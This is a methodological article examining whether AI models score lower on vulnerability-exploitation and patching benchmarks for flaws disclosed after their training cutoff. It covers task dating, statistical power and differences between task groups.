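If models benefit from having seen a vulnerability in training, they should score lower on vulnerabilities that became public after their cutoff. Several teams have looked for this drop, and most found none they could distinguish from chance. But the studies had few newer tasks, some dates were unclear, and the newer tasks sometimes differed from the older ones in ways other than age.

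The models in these comparisons are mostly from 2024 and 2025, so their scores don't show what current systems can do. The best agent in the original SEC-bench paper solved 34% of the patching tasks, whereas Shen and colleagues measured 97.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol on a larger version of the benchmark. The older results are still useful as tests of the method.

### The published results

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) picked 15 flaws at random from each side of the cutoff and asked two models to write a proof of concept for each flaw and, as a separate task, a patch. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,507 flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 software projects. Its agents received the vulnerable code and a short description of the flaw, and had to produce an input that crashed the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. Pu and colleagues split the 100 Linux kernel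 flaws they had used to test K-REPRO.

Two studies tested models on flaws in Java programs. In *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, Dozono, Engesser and colleagues gave five models the vulnerable versions of the files that a fix had changed. The models had to name the methods (named blocks of code) that needed changing, and naming one correctly counted as success. In *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) had models label individual methods as vulnerable or not.

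| Study | Tasks dated by | Model | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, proof of concept | CVE reservation | GPT-4o | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 0 of 15 | 0.27 overall |
| | | Claude 3 Haiku | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | |
| Lee and colleagues, patching | CVE reservation | GPT-4o | 5 of 15 (33.3%) | 6 of 15 (40.0%) | |
| | | Claude 3 Haiku | 3 of 15 (20.0%) | 2 of 15 (13.3%) | |
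| Wang and colleagues | "Disclosure date" | GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | 0.13 |
| | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 0.87 |
| | | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | 0.86 |
| | | o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | 0.77 |
| Pu and colleagues | Patch submission | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 34 of 58 (58.6%) | 22 of 42 (52.4%) | 0.55 |
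| | | GPT-5.1 Codex | 28 of 58 (48.3%) | 19 of 42 (45.2%) | 0.84 |
| Dozono and colleagues | Year of CVE record | GPT-4o | 80% of 81 | 58% of 19 | 0.04 |
| | | o3-mini | 73% of 81 | 47% of 19 | 0.03 |
| | | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% of 81 | 63% of 19 | 0.19 |
| | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% of 81 | 68% of 19 | 0.54 |
| | | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% of 81 | 42% of 19 | 1.00 |
| Szolnoki and Antal | CVE publication | GPT-4o | 0.488 (all tasks) | 0.528 | Not given |
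| | | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.444 (all tasks) | 0.480 | Not given |
| | | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.296 (all tasks) | 0.323 | Not given |
| | | DeepSeek-v3 | 0.302 (all tasks) | 0.286 | Not given |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model were equally good at both groups. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The last four rows give F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of vulnerable methods a model found with the share of its alarms that were correct. These rows compare the later tasks with all tasks because Szolnoki and Antal did not publish a separate score for the earlier ones.

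### Which date each study compared with the cutoff

SEC-bench's reservation dates can make a flaw look older or newer than it is, and JavaVulBench's publication dates can make one look newer. The other three studies need closer examination.

Wang and colleagues don't define "disclosure date" where they describe how they built CyberGym or where they analyze scores by cutoff. For a flaw found by OSS-Fuzz, it could mean at least four dates: when the service found the crash and reported it to the developers, when they committed a fix, when OSS-Fuzz recorded the flaw as fixed, and when the bug report became public. The second and third are close together, since Wang and colleagues looked for each fix among the commits from the last day before OSS-Fuzz recorded the flaw as fixed.

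If "disclosure" means either of those two dates, CyberGym effectively dates its tasks by the fix. If it means the date the bug report was made public, the fix may already have been public for some time. If it means the date of the private report, some flaws that were still secret at the cutoff would count as pre-cutoff tasks.

Seeing the fix early could help a model on this benchmark. GPT-4.1's success rate rose greatly when Wang and colleagues supplied extra material such as the crash trace and the patch. A model that remembered the patch would have some of that help in the standard setting. Remembering the commit message would not help, because every agent already receives a paraphrase of it as the description.

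K-REPRO gives the agent the fix, so the leak that matters is exploit code or a technical write-up, which may come out well after the patch. Pu and colleagues split the flaws by the patch submission time recorded in the KernelCTF reports, with a cutoff of 30 September 2024. This works well for the later group, because an exploit for a flaw patched after the cutoff would normally come out after the cutoff too. But the earlier group may include flaws patched in the summer of 2024 whose exploits came out that winter. The models could not have learned those exploits, so if memory of exploits helps, these flaws would lower the earlier group's score and hide part of that effect.

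Dozono and colleagues split the CVEs at the start of 2023 for all five models, although the earliest cutoff among those models is October 2023. Only one of the 19 CVEs after the split is from 2024, so the other 18 were published before the cutoffs of both Claude models, which are April and October 2024. For the other three models, any CVE published in the first nine months of 2023 also predates the cutoff. The fixes may be older than the CVEs themselves.

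The study therefore compares older flaws with newer ones, and the models could have seen many of the newer ones. If unfamiliarity caused the falls in score, they should be larger for the three models with 2023 cutoffs. The scores of GPT-4o and o3-mini did fall furthest, by 22 and 25 percentage points, compared with 15 and 7 for the two Claude models. But the score of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has a cutoff of November 2023, didn't fall at all. Each later task accounts for more than 5 points of a model's score on those tasks, so this pattern could easily be due to chance.

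Some tasks have no single date. For *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built 12 vulnerable web systems modelled on real security incidents. An attacker usually has to combine several weaknesses in a system. The system with the automation server Jenkins and the database Redis has 65 weaknesses with a CVE and 29 without. A tester could date it by its newest CVE, its oldest or the ones on the intended attack path. Weaknesses such as a poor password or a bad configuration have no CVE date.

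One of the 12 systems contains a zero-day flaw with no public documentation or proof of concept. This lack of public information is better evidence of novelty than most dates are, but it applies to only one system, on which Yang and colleagues ran each complete attack method three times.

### How large a fall could go unnoticed

A result of "no significant difference" can mean either that there is no difference or that the test was too small to detect one. A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size.

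The SEC-bench comparison had very little power to detect a fall in scores. With 15 tasks in each group, one task changes a score by 6.7 points, and no score in the table changed by more than one task. GPT-4o patched five of the earlier flaws. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, a fall would have been significant only if it had patched none of the later ones (p = 0.04). Claude 3 Haiku patched three of the earlier flaws, and even a fall to zero would not have been significant (p = 0.22). Neither model could have shown a significant fall in writing proofs of concept, because one had succeeded only once on the earlier flaws and the other had not succeeded at all.

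Random variation between runs is also larger than the differences in the table. Lee and colleagues ran another model, o3-mini, five times with the same agent program, and its scores averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points.

CyberGym is much larger, but only 88 to 142 of its tasks fall after each model's cutoff. Suppose GPT-4.1 really solves 10% of the tasks it could have seen and 5% of those it could not. Memory would then double its score. With the actual group sizes, the chance of detecting this can be worked out in four steps:

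1. The expected results are 136.5 successes in 1,365 tasks and 7.1 in 142. Together, that is 143.6 in 1,507, or 9.53%.
2. If both groups had this success rate, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(0.0953 × 0.9047 × (1/1,365 + 1/142)) = 2.59 points.
3. A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a gap as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 5.07 points.
4. The observed gap would vary around the true value of 5 points with a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90/1,365 + 0.05 × 0.95/142) = 2.00 points. It would exceed 5.07 points about 49% of the time.

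A test of this size would therefore miss a halving of the score about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, Wang and colleagues would have needed about 280 later tasks, twice as many as they had.

Their result for GPT-4.1 is close to this invented case. Its success rate fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. At its earlier rate, it would have solved about 14 of the 142 later tasks, but it solved eight. The p-value is 0.13 by Fisher's test and 0.11 by the test used in the calculation above. The data are compatible with anything from no fall to a fall of about seven points. Wang and colleagues present the result as part of their evidence that contamination has a limited effect, but on its own it is about as compatible with a large effect as with none.

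The other three models scored slightly higher on the later tasks, which is better evidence against a large effect, but still not strong evidence. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.5 points to a rise of 7.7, so it includes a six-point fall, which would have halved the model's score. o4-mini solved very few tasks, partly because it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so its score could not have fallen much.

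The results for the four models are also not independent. Wang and colleagues put every task disclosed after a model's cutoff into that model's later group, so the 88 newest tasks are in all four later groups. If those tasks happen to be easy, they raise all four later scores.

K-REPRO's groups are more even, at 58 and 42, and its success rates are far higher. Even so, the confidence interval for the stronger model's change in score runs from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 13. The true fall would have to be about 28 points, almost half the model's score, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The chance of detecting a 10-point fall was about one in six.

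Pu and colleagues also ran the stronger model a second time on all 100 flaws. It succeeded on 52, down from 56 in the first run. The model succeeded on 11 flaws only in the first run and on 7 only in the second, so the outcome changed for 18. The four-point difference between identical runs is not much smaller than the six-point difference between older and newer flaws. Averaging several runs would reduce this noise, but it would not add flaws to the later group.

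Another reason for caution about the significant results in the Java study is that Dozono and colleagues ran 15 tests, covering three measures for each of five models. Three tests had p-values below 0.05: GPT-4o and o3-mini on the share of flaws found, and o3-mini on F1. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 15 tests. A strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.0033, and the lowest was 0.029. All the models were tested on the same 19 later flaws, so an unusual set of flaws could have produced all three significant results.

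Newer models can score too high for the comparison to be useful, whereas the weak models in SEC-bench scored too low. An agent that passes 97% of a benchmark has almost no room to do better on familiar tasks, so its scores before and after the cutoff will be close whether or not it remembers anything. Testers then need harder tasks or stricter scoring to learn much from the comparison.

### How misdated tasks shrink the gap

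The power calculation assumed that every task was on the correct side of the cutoff. Misdated tasks narrow the gap between the groups and so lower the chance of detecting it.

Let g be the true gap between a model's success rates on tasks it could have seen and on tasks it could not. Let m be the share of the later group that was in fact public before the cutoff, and u the share of the earlier group that was not. If the tasks are otherwise alike:

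**Visible gap = (1 − m − u) × g**

Using a publication date mainly places vulnerabilities that were already public at the cutoff in the later group. If 30% of the later tasks are misdated this way and the model solves them as often as the earlier ones, a true gap of 5 points appears as 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points. Using a reservation date can cause the same error and also place vulnerabilities that were still secret at the cutoff in the earlier group. If 10% of the earlier tasks are also misdated and the model solves them only as often as correctly dated later ones, the measured gap shrinks to 3 points.

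The table repeats the calculation for GPT-4.1's group sizes with 30% of the later tasks misdated. The model's expected score on the later group is then 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% = 6.5%.

| | All later tasks dated correctly | 30% of later tasks misdated |
|---|---|---|
| Expected scores, earlier and later | 10% and 5% | 10% and 6.5% |
| Visible gap | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Gap needed for significance | 5.1 points | 5.1 points |
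| Standard error of the observed gap | 2.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Chance of detecting the gap | 49% | 23% |
| Later tasks needed for an 80% chance | About 280 | About 780 |

Misdating almost a third of the tasks cuts the chance of detection by more than half and nearly triples the number of later tasks needed for a reliable test. A builder who wants to detect a modest effect may therefore save effort by dating tasks carefully instead of collecting more.

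The share of misdated tasks in CyberGym is unknown, but 30% is probably too high if its disclosure dates are close to the fix dates. Szolnoki and Antal list a June 2024 cutoff for GPT-4.1-mini. If GPT-4.1 has the same cutoff, the tasks dated after it span about ten months, up to April 2025. For 30% of those tasks to be misdated, the fixes would have to precede the disclosure dates by about three months on average.

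The calculation also assumes that a model has memorized recent fixes as well as old ones. If it has memorized recent fixes less well, its scores on the misdated tasks will fall between its scores on the two groups, and the visible gap will shrink by less than 30%.

Misdating can hide a drop in scores after the cutoff, but it can't plausibly make the drop look like a rise. The visible gap would reverse only if m and u added up to more than 100%, which would mean that most tasks were on the wrong side of the cutoff. When a model scores higher on later tasks, chance or a difference in the tasks is a likelier explanation.

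### When the newer tasks are different

A model may score lower on tasks from after the cutoff because the newer flaws are harder, even if it did not remember the older tasks. If the newer flaws are easier, their lower difficulty could hide a real effect of memory.

JavaVulBench probably contains such a difference. Three of the four models in the table scored higher on the later tasks than on all tasks. Szolnoki and Antal write that all four of the strongest models improved, but their figures show DeepSeek-v3 falling from 0.302 to 0.286. They suggest that the older flaws are harder variants. Because "all tasks" includes the later ones, the difference between later and earlier scores must be larger than the difference between later and overall scores.

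For GPT-4o, only 12% of the methods in the full test set predate the cutoff. Szolnoki and Antal calculated the F1 scores on a sample of 200 methods. If the sample has the same proportions, about 25 of its methods predate the cutoff, and leaving them out raised GPT-4o's F1 by 0.04. A few unusual methods could account for that increase. F1 also depends on the share of methods that are vulnerable. If that share is higher after the cutoff, F1 can rise even if the model is no better at distinguishing vulnerable methods from non-vulnerable ones.

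Pu and colleagues checked for differences of this sort before comparing K-REPRO's scores. They looked first at race conditions, which are flaws that depend on timing. The stronger model reproduced only 29% of these, compared with 64% of the other flaws. Race conditions made up 24.1% of the earlier group and 23.8% of the later one, so they can't explain the difference in scores.

The check was worth making because a change in the types of flaw could have lowered the score without any contribution from memory. If half of the later flaws had been race conditions, the model's expected success rate on them would have been about 47%, compared with 56% for the full set. That nine-point fall would have been larger than the six-point fall observed.

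They also compared types of memory error. An out-of-bounds flaw lets a program read or write outside a block of memory, while a use-after-free flaw lets it use memory it has already released. Excluding race conditions, the stronger model reproduced 13 of 15 out-of-bounds flaws but only 36 of 60 that involved using memory after its release or releasing it again. Out-of-bounds flaws again made up similar shares of the two groups, 15.5% before the cutoff and 17.5% after. This makes the K-REPRO comparison the most careful of the five, although the groups could still differ in other ways, such as how much the commit messages reveal.

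Wang and colleagues checked the length of CyberGym's reference proofs of concept, a rough measure of difficulty. Agents did best when the reference was under 10 bytes long and succeeded only around 10% of the time when it was over 100 bytes. The lengths were distributed similarly before and after the cutoff.

But the two groups of tasks have different origins. Wang and colleagues took 1,368 tasks from ARVO, an existing collection of OSS-Fuzz flaws, using its entries up to 31 July 2024, and gathered 139 newer tasks themselves. The newer batch must therefore make up 139 of the 142 tasks after GPT-4.1's cutoff, and all of the tasks after the cutoffs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5. All tasks went through the same quality filters, which makes a large difference between the collections less likely. Still, any other difference between them would look like an effect of the cutoff.

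Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 without the description of the flaw. Memory of the older flaws should help most here, because the model has to find the target without being told anything about it. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of all tasks and on 5 of the 142 later ones (also 3.5%). These results give no sign that the model relied on having seen the older flaws, though five successes are very few.

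Quick successes in K-REPRO also suggest that the models weren't copying exploits from memory. The stronger model reproduced six flaws with the first program it uploaded, and three of them had been patched after the cutoff. The weaker model reproduced ten this way, including three patched after the cutoff. Since 42% of all the flaws were from after the cutoff, these figures are roughly what one would expect if memory made no difference. If the models had been copying, nearly all of the quick successes should have been older flaws.

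Dozono and colleagues avoided dates in a second comparison. They collected 35 flaws from Teamscale, a closed-source product made by a company where two of them work. The code and its fixes had never been public. On average, F1 was about 20 points lower than on the 100 open-source flaws, and precision, the share of alarms that were correct, fell from 56% to 34%. The drop in precision was significant for four of the five models.

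This result is much clearer than their split by year, but it has the same ambiguity. All 35 flaws come from one product, which may be unusually hard for a model to analyse. The mix of flaws also differs, with access-control flaws making up 25 of the 35 and 46 of the 100 open-source ones. Comparing flaws of the same type removes that difference, but the results are uneven. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.45 on access-control flaws and rose from 0.63 to 0.67 on injection flaws. The closed-source set has only ten injection flaws, but if unfamiliar code were the whole explanation, both scores should have fallen.

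Comparing models with different cutoffs would better separate the effects of memory and difficulty, because each model would face the same tasks. In CyberGym, the group sizes imply that 54 tasks fall after GPT-4.1's cutoff but before Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so only Claude could have seen them. Both models could have seen the older tasks, and neither could have seen the 88 newest. If memory matters, Claude's lead over GPT-4.1 should be larger on those 54 tasks than on the older or newer ones. If the 54 tasks are merely harder or easier, both models' scores should change similarly.

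### Scoring one benchmark under several rules

Each comparison in the table sorts its tasks by a single dating rule, so it tests both whether memory affects the score and whether the rule puts tasks on the correct side of the cutoff. Testing the rule itself would require scoring one benchmark under several rules. This needs no new model runs, because the tester can keep each task's results and change only the date that decides its group.

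The useful tasks are those that change sides. Suppose a tester knows when each fix became public and when each CVE record came out, and no other public trace is earlier. The tasks then fall into three main groups:

- fix and record both before the cutoff
- fix before the cutoff, record after it
- fix and record both after the cutoff.

The middle group, whose fixes came before the cutoff but whose CVEs were published after it, counts as new under the publication rule and old under the fix rule. If an early fix helps the model, this group should score higher than the newest group. If the two groups score the same in a large enough sample, publication dates would be good enough for that kind of task, even though they come later than the fixes.

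The middle group will usually be small. If it contained 30% of GPT-4.1's 142 later tasks, the tester would compare about 43 tasks with 99. With true success rates of 10% and 5%, the chance of a significant result would again be a little under one in four. Flaws whose CVE records arrive late may also differ from the others, for example because nobody recognised their fixes as security fixes at the time. The tester could check for this with a second model whose cutoff falls before all of these fixes, which should do better on the middle group only if those tasks are easier.

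The rules should fit the task. For CyberGym, a tester could compare the date each fix was committed with the date each bug report became public. For K-REPRO, it is more useful to compare the patch date with the date the exploit or write-up was published. Sorting by exploit date would move some flaws from the earlier group to the later one. If the models remember published exploits, the six-point gap should then widen.
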